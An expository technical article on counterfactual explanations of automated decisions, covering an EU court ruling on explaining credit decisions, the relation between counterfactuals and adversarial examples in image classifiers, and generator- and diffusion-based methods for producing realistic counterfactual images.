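So far, European law is more concerned with helping people understand and contest a decision than with helping them get a better one. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the European Union's Court of Justice considered a case in which a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. The credit agency later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good.

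The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court held (case C-203/22) that this means a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

On counterfactuals, the Court of Justice wrote that for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" an explanation "sufficiently transparent and intelligible" if it tells the person how far a variation in her data would have changed the result. In its non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court wrote that this "could in particular be appropriate".

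The Court permits this form of explanation but doesn't require it, and leaves the national court to judge whether it is enough. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment doesn't mention it. A bank would be unwise to assume that one counterfactual will always be enough, because the person must also be able to understand which of her data the system used, and a single counterfactual may omit most of them.

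The Court didn't say that the person must be able to bring about the variation. It sees the main purpose of the right as letting people express their point of view and contest the decision, and a change of age may be more useful for that than a change of savings. Trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from explaining. A company that believes the information would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see.

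## Why the same search on images returns noise

A refused loan applicant who reads "borrow £355 less" learns something about the bank's model. When the same kind of search starts from a photograph of a cat and stops once the network classifies the image as a dog, it usually returns an image that looks just like the original. The difference between the two images, when brightened, looks like coloured static.

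Suppose the score for "dog" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 inputs in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the weights have an average size of 0.001, and each input runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. Moving every input by a single step, in whichever direction raises the score, changes the score by

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 ≈ 0.59

That could take a score from 0.2 to 0.79, and nobody can see one step of brightness.

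If a coin toss decided the direction for each input, most of the effects would cancel. With every weight at 0.001 in size, the typical change would be √150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.0015, which is nearly 400 times smaller than with the chosen directions. The static looks random, but its pattern of ups and downs matches the signs of 150,528 weights.

The search has therefore succeeded in finding a small change that makes the network give the other answer. Researchers disagree about why this change seems to explain nothing.

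### Blaming the distance

Wachter and colleagues described the smallest change to an image that flips a classifier's decision as essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". They attributed the noise partly to the distance measures that attackers use, which favour many small changes.

Minimizing the sum of absolute changes, as they prefer, wouldn't help much in the example above. If every weight has magnitude 0.001, changing one input can add at most 0.001 to the score, because no input can move by more than 1. The search would need to change at least 590 inputs, spread over at least 197 pixels. The viewer would see a photograph with specks on it, which is no easier to interpret than static.

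Real networks can need far fewer changes. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point to a study by Jiawei Su and colleagues in which changing one pixel was enough, in the majority of cases, to make a network give a wrong label. The change is as sparse as it could be, and people can see it, but it still tells them nothing about how the network recognises a dog. (Wachter and colleagues cite the one-pixel study themselves, in a footnote to their complaint about distances.)

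Freiesleben doubts that measuring distance in the network's later layers, instead of in pixels, would be enough to avoid the noise. Those layers often respond to parts of objects, but some of their units respond to several unrelated things. The two photographs also look almost identical, so any distance that agrees with human judgment must be small between them, and a search that minimises it will still find the static. This seems to rule out the choice of distance as the only cause.

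### Blaming impossible images

Wachter and colleagues also suggested that the altered images lie slightly outside the space of real ones. Browne and Swift reply that people have printed adversarial images, photographed them with poor cameras, and still fooled the network. Edited pictures are also common, so it seems odd to call a picture impossible because somebody manipulated it.

The two sides mean different things by "possible". A printout proves that an adversarial image can exist, but not that a camera pointed at a cat would ever produce one by chance. The coin-toss figure suggests that it practically never would, and Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by accident.

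But people can understand a change even when it produces an input outside the data. Anybody can read a counterfactual in which an applicant has minus one child, and the bank can learn from it that its model gives a higher score for fewer children. An impossible photograph could be just as informative if people could name what had changed in it.

### Blaming the pixels

Browne and Swift think the search is the same for tabular data and images, and that only the meaning of the inputs determines whether its result explains anything. Income and age mean something to the person who gets the explanation, but the redness of one pixel doesn't. The things people look for in a picture are spread across many pixels.

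They would rather describe the change in terms of units inside the network. In their invented example, a network labels a picture "building", but would have labelled it "car" if a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had been at 0.87 instead of 0.32. This only works if the units have clear meanings. Chris Olah and colleagues found a unit that responds to several kinds of sports ball, but also found another that responds to cats, foxes and cars.

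People don't read pictures one pixel at a time, so changes to pixels can carry a readable explanation even though, as Browne and Swift point out, a list of pixel values would make a useless letter. If someone darkens a few dozen pixels so that the upper loop of a handwritten 3 closes, anyone can see that it has become a 9. Freiesleben cites methods that seem to make meaningful changes to images without first working out what the network's internal units mean. He also cites attacks on tables, where every column has a name, that deliberately change the columns experts consider irrelevant. The remaining question is why the search returns static when it could have closed the loop.

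### Blaming misclassification

Freiesleben's own answer is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, whereas a counterfactual may be classified correctly. To show the difference, he imagines a classifier that gives the true label to every input that has one. This classifier has no adversarial examples because it never misclassifies an input, but it still has counterfactuals, since a search can turn a 3 into a 9 and report what changed.

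This shows that the two concepts differ, but not that the search would return good explanations, even on a perfect classifier. Many images have no true label, such as a scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 9, and the argument places no constraint on the classifier's output for them. The nearest image that changes the output could well be one of these.

The test is also hard to apply to loans. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets the loan by claiming two more pets than she has. To call that a misclassification, someone has to know the right decision for a person with two more pets. Browne and Swift point out that when a bank uses a model to decide who gets credit, there is no independent truth to check the decision against. Repayment would provide one, but nobody can observe it for a customer who doesn't exist. Freiesleben suggests treating a changed decision as a mistake if the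 change comes from a feature that has no causal effect on the outcome. The pets example would then count as a mistake, but he admits that causal models may not suit pixels.

Freiesleben's second, less important criterion is distance. A counterfactual must be the nearest input to the original that gets a different output, while an adversarial example only has to be near enough for the attacker's purposes. He therefore criticises CADEX, which doesn't guarantee finding the nearest such input. Most researchers define counterfactuals more loosely and would still count CADEX's results.

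Freiesleben argues that the search on images so often ends in a mistake mostly because the space of possible images is so empty. Training images of different classes are far apart, but the network has to assign one of a few labels to every point in between. The nearest point with another label is therefore probably in a region without training examples, where the network's labels are unreliable. He draws on Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin, who argued that adversarial examples occur where the decision boundary is tilted so that it passes close to the real data.

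If that were the whole story, the static would reveal only how the network guesses in places where it has no data.

### Static that predicts the label

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the noise often contains real evidence about the class that the network has learned to use but people can't see.

Suppose every photograph of a cat or a dog came down to two numbers. The first describes the ears. It averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second describes a very faint texture in the fur, which averages 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. The ears alone would identify 84% of the animals and the texture alone 99%. If both numbers follow bell curves and vary independently, the most accurate classifier is

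score = 2 × ears + 250 × texture

where a positive score means "cat". A typical cat scores 2 + 12.5 = 14.5.

| Change to a typical cat | Ears | Texture | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 | 14.5 | cat |
| Ears of a typical dog | −1 | 0.05 | 10.5 | cat |
| Texture lowered by 0.06 | 1 | −0.01 | −0.5 | dog |

The search will correctly change the texture, because that is what the classifier uses. To get "dog" from the ears alone, it would have to lower them by more than 7.25, far beyond the range of real dogs. The search would also change the texture under Wachter's recommended distance, where the smallest sufficient change is about 1.2 for texture and about 6.9 for ears.

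The texture is such good evidence that this boundary tilts too, running almost parallel to the ear axis and very close to the cats.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature f useful if it agrees with the true label on average. If y is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, this means the average of y·f(x) is above zero. A useful feature is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image. If the attacker can move each number by 0.1, the average for the ears falls from 1 to 0.9 and the average for the texture falls from 0.05 to −0.05, so the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network only for accuracy, so it does not favor the ears for being robust.

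To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. They took each training image, picked a class at random, and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the image to that class. Then they relabelled the image with that class, so a picture of a dog that the network now classified as a cat was labelled a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on normal ones with the correct labels.

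In a harder version, the new class depended on the old one, so every dog, for example, became a cat. A network that learned the visible shapes from these images would get the normal test images wrong. They also ran both versions on a set of larger photographs from ImageNet.

| Training images | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on normal ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| Originals, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
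| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed other class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new networks learned to recognise real dogs from pictures in which the only evidence of a dog was an invisible adversarial change. This is very hard to explain if the changes only exploit unreliable predictions in empty regions.

It also explains why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, since both learn many of the same faint features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network.

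The static may be a faithful explanation that people can't read. For the cat, "lower the texture by 0.06" is accurate, but people can't see the change. An explanation about ears would be easy to read, but it would misrepresent how the classifier works. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that, as long as models rely on such features, nobody should expect explanations that are both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. A method that makes the picture cleaner may hide what the network used. They think the remedy has to start in training. In another experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep only the features used by a robust model (one trained to resist adversarial changes). Ordinary training on these images produced networks that were much harder to fool.

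### What later work made of it

Several research groups scrutinised the result in the online journal *Distill*. Buckner (2020) reports in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* that even the initially sceptical groups eventually replicated and extended it. They also found some limits. Gabriel Goh showed that in the random version a little of the accuracy can come from visible features, because the adversarial change shifts those slightly towards the new label too. The fixed version avoids this problem because its visible features point to the wrong class.

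Preetum Nakkiran's objection matters more for explanations. He constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. A network trained on them doesn't learn to classify normal images, and they don't fool other networks. Some static is therefore a quirk of one network, and it looks like the static that does use predictive features. The mislabelling experiment can't distinguish the two kinds for a single decision, because it needs a whole training set of altered images.

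Buckner, a philosopher, asks whether the predictive features are real properties of cats and dogs. They might be more like lens flare, which can be useful for prediction without being part of the scene. This matters to a biologist who hopes to learn about proteins from a network that predicts their shape, but less to someone explaining the network's decision, because the network used the feature either way. Buckner also doubts that people would ever feel they understood an explanation based on features they can't perceive, which is a problem for both.

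Some evidence suggests that people can partly read adversarial images. Buckner describes experiments in which Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone showed people such images and asked which label a machine would choose. People did better than chance on most of the images. However, many of these were visible nonsense patterns, and it is much easier to recognise something vaguely like a dog in one of those than in a change too faint to see.

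Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer a different account of what the static contains. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition, but the features then interfere with each other. Suppose a "dog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of a hundred unrelated features. Raising one of these by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to "dog", but raising all of them adds 1. Few features are active at once on normal images, so the interference stays small, but an attacker can activate all hundred together.

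On this account, the static is a mixture of features that are unrelated to dogs but share directions with a feature that is related. The static would still be faithful to the network, but even a perfect description of it would be a long list of things irrelevant to dogs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can still learn something from the mislabelled images because the mixtures draw on features that are useful elsewhere.

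Gorton and Lewis's best evidence comes from toy models that represent 100 features with 20 units. The models with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, they could test only the second effect, and only indirectly. They trained another kind of network to separate an image network's activity into features. It did this more accurately for image networks trained against attacks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. Nobody has yet reduced superposition in a real image network to see whether the adversarial examples go away.

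The two accounts may be compatible. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training against attacks makes a network drop its non-robust features, so it has fewer features to represent and less superposition. On artificial data where the researchers knew which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. It is not yet known whether the same happens with photographs.

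### Attacks and explanations on tables

Pawelczyk and colleagues directly compared the results of attacks and counterfactual methods on tabular data. They used three datasets. In Adult, the task is to classify 48,842 people's incomes as above or below $50,000. In COMPAS, it is to recommend for or against bail for 10,000 American defendants. The third dataset is the 1,000 German loans.

They first showed that if the network is close to linear around the original input, the distance between Wachter's counterfactual and the result of DeepFool or Carlini and Wagner's attack can't exceed a limit that depends on how steep the score is, how far it is from the target, and the settings of the searches. With suitable settings the results are the same, as in the earlier derivation for DeepFool with a linear score.

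They proved a similar limit for the counterfactual method C-CHVAE and the attack NAE, which both use a generator that produces data from a short code. Both methods look for a nearby code that makes the generator produce an input with another label. The distance between their results is at most the sum of the two search distances, multiplied by the largest factor by which the generator can stretch a distance between codes. All the results in the experiments stayed within these limits.

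Pawelczyk and colleagues also ranked the features by the change each method made to them, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 means that two methods ranked the features identically, and 0 means that the rankings were unrelated. These are the averages for small neural networks:

| Counterfactual method | Attack | COMPAS | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter's | DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Wachter's | Carlini and Wagner's | 0.93 | 0.92 |
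| Wachter's | NAE (generator) | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| C-CHVAE (generator) | DeepFool | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| C-CHVAE (generator) | Carlini and Wagner's | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| C-CHVAE (generator) | NAE (generator) | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The results depended much more on whether a method used a generator than on whether it was designed as an attack or an explanation. On the German loans, C-CHVAE, an explanation method that uses a generator, had a correlation of 0.99 with NAE, an attack that also uses one, and 0.72 with each of the two attacks that don't.

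The experiment's setup makes the agreement less surprising. All the methods used straight-line distance instead of the one Wachter and colleagues recommended. Every feature was free to change, so no rules separated advice from attack. The two generator methods also shared a generator, and Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that they solve the same problem in this case. The experiment shows that the searches are nearly interchangeable when the distance and the rules are the same. A bank that forbids changes to age and divides each change by the feature's typical spread could get very different results from an attacker's.

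Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether companies that issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. The correlations aren't evidence either way, because they measure how similar the changes are to each other, not how the changes relate to the truth about the customers.

On tabular data, the search gives a readable sentence about a loan. Nearly the same search on a photograph gives unreadable static, so the difference must come from the data, the network or the person looking at the result, rather than from the algorithm.

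Tables have too few columns to show how the static arises. The German data have 61 after encoding. With the weights and step size from the photograph, changing all 61 would move the score by about 0.0002, compared with 0.59 for the photograph. A table's weights are usually much larger, but a person can still read through every change in 61 columns. A high correlation also wouldn't mean much for photographs, because two searches could rank all 150,528 inputs in the same order and both still return static.

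## Keeping the changed image on the data manifold

Real photographs lie on the data manifold, and a search that starts from a photograph of a cat and returns static has left it. A bank can write rules that exclude impossible loan applications, but nobody can specify what makes a set of 150,528 pixel values look like a photograph. Researchers therefore train a second model on real images and use it to keep the search close to those images.

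### Penalties and prototypes

An autoencoder is one such model. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder rebuilds the image from the code. Because it learns from real images, it usually rebuilds those well and strange ones badly. In 2018, Dhurandhar and colleagues turned this into a penalty on unrealistic results:

γ |x′ − AE(x′)|²

Here x′ is the changed image, AE(x′) is the autoencoder's copy of it, and γ (gamma) sets the weight of the penalty.

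The penalty is low for anything that resembles real data, even if it doesn't resemble the new class. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) shows a handwritten 5 that a classifier labels as a 3 after a small change, although it still looks like a 5. The paper also gives the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding bedrooms may raise the valuation above that, but most houses above £500,000 also have more floor space.

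Their remedy is to pull the search towards a prototype, a typical example of the new class. They run the classifier on a sample of training images to see which class it gives each one. For each class, they average the K codes nearest to the original image's code, and this average is the prototype. They then pick the nearest prototype of another class and add a second penalty:

θ |ENC(x′) − prototype|²

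ENC(x′) is the code of the changed image, and θ (theta) is another weight.

Van Looveren and Klaise made 1,500 counterfactuals of handwritten digits with each version of the search. To measure realism, they trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and divided the error of the new digit's autoencoder on each counterfactual by the error of the old digit's. A ratio below 1 means the counterfactual looks more like the new digit than the old one.

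| Terms in the search | Time | Steps | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and distance | 13.1 s | 5,158 | 1.56 |
| The same, with the autoencoder penalty | 8.4 s | 2,380 | 1.36 |
| The same, with the prototype penalty | 3.1 s | 835 | 1.16 |
| The same, with both penalties | 2.3 s | 497 | 1.21 |
| Distance and prototype only | 1.9 s | 777 | 1.10 |

Prototypes made the search faster and the digits more convincing. But even the best ratio was above 1, so by this measure the average result still looked slightly more like the old digit.

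The last version doesn't use the classifier's gradient. This helps when the gradient isn't available, because estimating it for a 28-by-28-pixel image takes 1,568 runs of the classifier per step. But the classifier then only labels the sample and determines when the search stops. Two classifiers that label the sample identically would produce the same search path even if they rely on different features, so the result mostly describes how the classes differ in the data.

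### Searching among codes

A stricter approach is to change the code instead of the image, and let the decoder draw the result. Shalmali Joshi and colleagues introduced this method, REVISE, in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (2019). They used a variational autoencoder (VAE), whose training also pushes the codes into a bell-shaped cloud with few gaps, so that a code between two familiar ones usually decodes to something realistic. The space of codes is the latent space. As Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) restate it in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, REVISE minimises

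d(x, g(z)) + λ · loss(f(g(z)), y′)

over the code z, where g is the decoder, f is the classifier and y′ is the wanted class. This is Wachter's formula with g(z) in place of x′.

*Latent-CF* (2020) proposes a simpler version as a baseline. It encodes the input with an ordinary autoencoder and follows the gradient through the latent space until the new class is probable enough. *Clarity* (2022) trains the classifier directly on the codes, which makes the gradient up to ten times faster to compute because it no longer passes through the decoder. This only helps someone who is free to choose the classifier, since it can't explain an existing one that takes pixels as input.

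*Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) uses a normalizing flow instead of an autoencoder, because autoencoders lose information. A flow is an invertible network, so each image has exactly one code and each code returns exactly one image. The method computes the code z = g⁻¹(x), follows the gradient of the target class with respect to z until that class's probability passes a threshold, and outputs g(z). Like CADEX, it drops the distance term and stops early.

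In one example, the classifier labels a person in a photograph as not blond. Following the gradient in either pixel space or the latent space produces an image that it labels blond with a probability of about 0.99. The change made in pixel space looks like noise, but a person can see and describe the change made in the latent space.

### What the generator does to the gradient

The difference comes from the generator's Jacobian, J, a table of slopes that lists how fast each pixel changes with each number in the code. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀ∇f, where ∇f is the ordinary pixel gradient. A step of size η in the code is therefore

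Δz = η Jᵀ∇f

and the image changes by approximately

Δx ≈ J Δz = η J Jᵀ∇f

A search in pixels would have changed it by η∇f. The generator has inserted the factor J Jᵀ.

Suppose an image can move in two directions, one that keeps it realistic and one that doesn't. A step of 1 in the code moves the image by 1 in the realistic direction, but by only 0.01 in the unrealistic one, because the training images hardly vary that way. These two numbers are the singular values of J. The factor J Jᵀ multiplies each part of the gradient by the square of its singular value, here 1 and 0.0001. A pixel gradient of (0.2, 5) becomes

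(0.2 × 1, 5 × 0.0001) = (0.2, 0.0005)

The pixel search would have moved 25 times as far in the unrealistic direction as in the realistic one, whereas the latent search moves 400 times as far in the realistic direction as in the unrealistic one.

Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a well-trained flow, the factor for directions that lead off the manifold approaches zero as the layer of real data around the manifold gets thinner. Under the stronger assumption that the generator can produce all of the real data, they proved a similar result for autoencoders and GANs (generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones).

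### Where the argument stops holding

The formula for Δx is only accurate for small steps, but the whole search may have to cover a large distance. If the score in the example has to rise by 1 and the slopes stay the same, the pixel search needs a change of (0.008, 0.2), and the latent search needs (4.7, 0.012). Codes usually follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so codes 4.7 from the centre almost never occurred in the generator's training, and its output for them may be unrecognizable.

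In a real generator, J also changes from place to place. Zaher and colleagues argue that plain gradient steps ignore this curvature and often stray off the manifold, so their method searches along geodesics (shortest paths on a curved surface) instead. Staying on the manifold isn't enough either, since a realistic image can still fool a classifier.

The score can also still depend on a direction in which the image moves less. In the invented example, the typical cat's score was 2 × ears + 250 × texture, and the texture was invisible. Suppose a generator has one code number for each feature. Raising the ears number by 1 moves the ears by 1, and raising the texture number by 1 moves the texture by 0.02, which is how much each feature varies within a class. The factor J Jᵀ then turns the gradient (2, 250) into (2, 0.1), although the weight on texture in the score is still 250.

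| Search | Ears | Texture | Score | Fall in score due to texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.05 | 14.5 | |
| Follows the plain gradient | 0.9995 | −0.008 | 0 | 14.499 of 14.5 |
| Follows the gradient in the code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12.5 of 14.5 |

The latent search returns an animal whose ears are halfway between a cat's and a dog's. The texture still accounts for 86% of the fall in the score, but anyone looking at the image would conclude that the classifier relies on ears. The generator has made the explanation readable by adding a visible change that was hardly needed to lower the score.

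### Adding noise and removing it

Most recent methods for photographs use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. The training examples are mixtures of a real image x₀ and random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the image gradually disappears. At ᾱₜ = 0.8, the image has 89% of its original strength and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.45. A network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. Generating a new image starts with pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step.

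To make a counterfactual, one adds enough noise to the original photograph to hide the fine detail but not the composition. Denoising then produces a similar picture with new details. The classifier's gradient can steer those details towards the new class, but ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images. The main methods differ in how they handle this problem.

DiME, which Guillaume Jeanneret, Loïc Simon and Frédéric Jurie introduced in 2022, runs the classifier only on clean images. At each noise level, it fully denoises a copy of the image, computes a loss based on the clean copy's class and its similarity to the original, and uses the gradient to adjust the noisy image. With 60 noise levels to go through, this would take 60 + 59 + … + 1 = 1,830 denoising steps. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026)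 report about 1,800 steps per counterfactual.

FastDiME avoids the inner loop by solving the mixing equation for x₀:

x₀ ≈ (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) × predicted noise) / √ᾱₜ

This estimate takes one step, and Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026), in *CounterFlow*, report that it makes the method roughly 20 times faster.

DVCE (Augustin and colleagues, 2022) denoises only once and adds a second, robust classifier, whose gradients tend to be easier for people to interpret. DVCE uses the robust classifier's gradient if it lies within a set angle of the explained classifier's gradient. Otherwise, it uses the direction within that angle that is closest to the robust classifier's gradient. This improves the images, but part of what they show comes from the robust classifier instead of the one being explained.

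ACE, which Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie introduced in 2023, comes closest to a constrained adversarial attack. It adds noise to the current image, denoises it, classifies the result, and passes the gradient back through all these steps. Bender and colleagues explain that this suppresses part of the gradient that points away from the manifold. The algebra is the same as for latent search, except that the image itself replaces the latent code. If J is the denoiser's Jacobian, a small gradient step of size η changes the denoised image by about ηJ Jᵀ∇f.

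### Repainting what didn't need to change

Denoising can alter the whole picture, including parts that have nothing to do with the decision. ACE therefore finishes by restoring the regions that barely changed. Pasting the original pixels back would leave visible edges, so it uses RePaint, a method for filling in missing parts of images. A mask m is 1 where the change should stay and 0 elsewhere. At each denoising step, the image becomes

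m · xₜ + (1 − m) · (original image with the same amount of noise)

The denoiser sees both parts together and can blend them at the border. (Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, print this equation with m and 1 − m swapped, which would restore exactly the regions that were supposed to change.)

Restoring pixels can also undo the change in the classifier's decision. Bender and colleagues' method repaints after every step of the search instead of once at the end, so it tests the classifier on images in which the regions meant to stay unchanged have already been restored.

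### Flow matching

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do not use the classifier's gradient in *LeapFactual*. They report that the gradient often fades before a latent search reaches the new class, particularly when there are many classes and the path crosses several others.

The method uses flow matching, another way of turning noise into data. For noise z₀, the code z₁ of a real image, and a time t between 0 and 1, the point (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁ lies on the straight line between z₀ and z₁. A network learns to output the velocity z₁ − z₀ at that point. Following the learned velocities from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into a realistic code, and following them backwards turns the code into noise.

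Cao and colleagues also give the network the classifier's label for each image. Suppose the image is a handwritten 9 and the target is 7. Running the flow backwards with the label 9 removes what makes it a 9 and keeps the handwriting style. Running it forwards with the label 7 then produces a 7 in the same handwriting. A full backward and forward pass replaces everything that depends on the class, so LeapFactual makes many partial passes, called leaps, and checks the label after each.

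On a set of handwritten digits with measured shapes, they compared it with a latent gradient search and with a generator that takes the class as an input:

| Method | Reached the target label | Average change in stroke thickness |
|---|---|---|
| Latent gradient search | 82.8% | 17% |
| Class-conditional generator | 94.2% | 9% |
| LeapFactual | 98.7% | 8% |

Since LeapFactual needs only labels, it could also explain people's judgements. Cao and colleagues simulated a human judge with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP labelled each face as either "smiling face" or "face". Its label had changed for 70.6% of 1,024 faces after five leaps, and for 99.3% after twenty.

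An optional final stage pushes the image past the boundary to a more typical example of the new class. This might be useful for the halfway animal, whose texture of 0 is two and a half standard deviations from the average of either species. Cao and colleagues call the resulting counterfactuals reliable, and tested them on photographs of galaxies. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data was 81.1% accurate. Adding ordinary counterfactuals to its training data, labelled with their target class, lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while adding the reliable ones raised it to 82.4%.

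The reliable ones are clearly better for training, but I am less sure they are better for explanation if the aim is to find the classifier's mistakes.

The ordinary ones probably made poor training data because the classifier was wrong about many of them, and an auditor needs to see those errors.

CounterFlow, the method of Sevellec and colleagues, works directly on pixels, without using noise or codes. During training, it pairs each image with a similar one from another class and learns velocities that lead straight from one to the other. A single pass then turns an image into its counterfactual. This shifts computation to training, which uses the classifier's labels and gradient, so a new classifier needs a new flow.

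### When the copy isn't the photograph

A method that works on latent codes explains the decoder's copy of a photograph, which usually differs from the original even before the method changes the code. VAE copies tend to be blurry. GANs don't come with an encoder, so one has to search for a code whose image resembles the original. Flows copy images perfectly, but each of their layers is as large as the image, so they need a lot of memory. According to *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023), flows are also less expressive than VAEs and GANs because they must be invertible.

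Blur can change the explanation without changing the label. Suppose a decoder loses the fur texture, so that its copy of the typical cat has a texture of 0. The copy scores 2 instead of 14.5, which still means "cat". The search now reaches "dog" by moving the ears from 1 to just below 0, so the explanation includes only the ears. On the real photograph, the same change to the ears would lower the score only to 12.5.

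One should therefore compare the classifier's scores, not just its labels, on the photograph and its unedited copy. LeapFactual takes its starting label from the copy. Cao and colleagues also measured the changes to their digits against the copies, so their stroke thickness figures exclude any changes the VAE had already made.

### Features that change together

A generator learns which features occur together, and it may change them together even if the classifier responds to only one. Qiao and colleagues found that when ACE made faces look older, dark patches appeared on the chins in some images of women. They attribute the patches to the correlation between beards and age among the men in the data.

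CECAS tries to prevent changes to spurious features. It runs an attack through a diffusion model, much as ACE does, but first splits the classifier's internal features into a causal part and a spurious part. An auxiliary classifier learns to predict the label from the spurious part alone, and CECAS penalizes the search whenever that prediction changes, then follows the search with a repainting step.

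The table shows their results for changing whether a face is smiling in CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. FID measures how much the statistics of two sets of images differ, so lower is better. The split version of FID compares the changed images with photographs other than their own originals.

| Method | Flip rate | FID | Split FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 90.0% | 15.8 | 26.8 |
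| ACE | 77.5% | 5.9 | 38.2 |
| CECAS | 97.9% | 3.9 | 26.6 |

ACE has a much better plain FID than DiME but a worse split FID. Plain FID improves when a method leaves most of the photograph unchanged, so it is a poor measure of whether the changed part looks real. CECAS also had higher flip rates than ACE on three pairs of animals from ImageNet, but all of those percentages are multiples of one thirtieth. If each test used 30 images, CECAS's lead of 83.3% to 80% on Persian and Egyptian cats is a difference of one image.

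Qiao and colleagues base the causal part of CECAS on the doubtful assumption that the spurious features are independent of the causal ones, which determine the label. If that were true, the spurious features couldn't help predict the label, and the auxiliary classifier would have nothing to learn.

Their experiment also shows that the penalty can conceal how the classifier makes decisions. As they raised the penalty's weight, the flip rate fell, and they concluded that many of the earlier flips had depended on spurious shortcuts. But the classifier uses those shortcuts, so an explanation that holds them fixed can hide part of its behavior. Similarly, a bank that holds sex fixed when searching for changes that would reverse a decision can give applicants better advice, but the search is less useful for checking whether the decision depended on sex. Even the dark patches might have been informative,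 which one could test by removing a patch, leaving the other signs of age, and running the classifier again.

### Faults that a generator can't draw

Oueslati and colleagues let the user choose what changes. Their diffusion model, C-VCE, contains a layer that describes each face with named concepts, such as "smiling" or "young". The user switches one concept, and the model predicts the noise twice, with and without the switch. It then exaggerates the difference:

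noise = (1 + w) × (prediction with the switch) − w × (prediction without it)

At the preferred setting of w = 3, the difference is multiplied by four. A mask based on a classifier's gradient limits the change to the relevant region and returns the rest of the face to the original.

On CelebA, a larger collection of celebrity faces, C-VCE flipped the classifier's decision for 97.9% of the images, against 99.8% for L-DVCE, a version of DVCE that works on codes. C-VCE's average change per pixel was 31% smaller. Oueslati and colleagues also used both methods to try to add beards to women, a combination that is rare in CelebA. L-DVCE succeeded in 74.8% of cases, with visible flaws. C-VCE succeeded in 1.3% and left the other faces mostly unchanged.

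C-VCE's results respect the correlations in the data, which Oueslati and colleagues count in its favour. But this is a serious problem for someone checking a model. Suppose a face classifier fails whenever a woman has facial hair. A search with C-VCE would almost never produce an image that reveals the fault, and the person checking could mistake the lack of a counterfactual for evidence that the classifier is sound.

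Dombrowski and colleagues require counterfactuals to be realistic because explanations should describe how a model behaves on realistic data. That is a good reason to exclude static, but a poor one to exclude women with facial hair, who exist and will appear in the images a deployed classifier processes. A generator can exclude them anyway, because it learns only what was common in its training data.

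Many of a classifier's faults come from its training data. A classifier can only learn a shortcut such as a watermark from its training images, so a generator trained on the same images can usually draw it. This works well if some smiling faces have the watermark and others don't. If smiles and the watermark nearly always occur together, the generator will tend to change both at once, and the picture won't show which one affected the classifier's decision.

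Bender and colleagues argue that a poor image that correctly shows what the classifier uses is more useful than a beautiful one that doesn't. By that standard, L-DVCE's clumsy beards are the more useful result, because they show that the classifier can recognise a beard on a woman and that C-VCE's failures came from the generator. Without a second method to compare, one can test the classifier by editing beards onto a few photographs of women by hand.

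## Preventing realistic images that only fool the classifier

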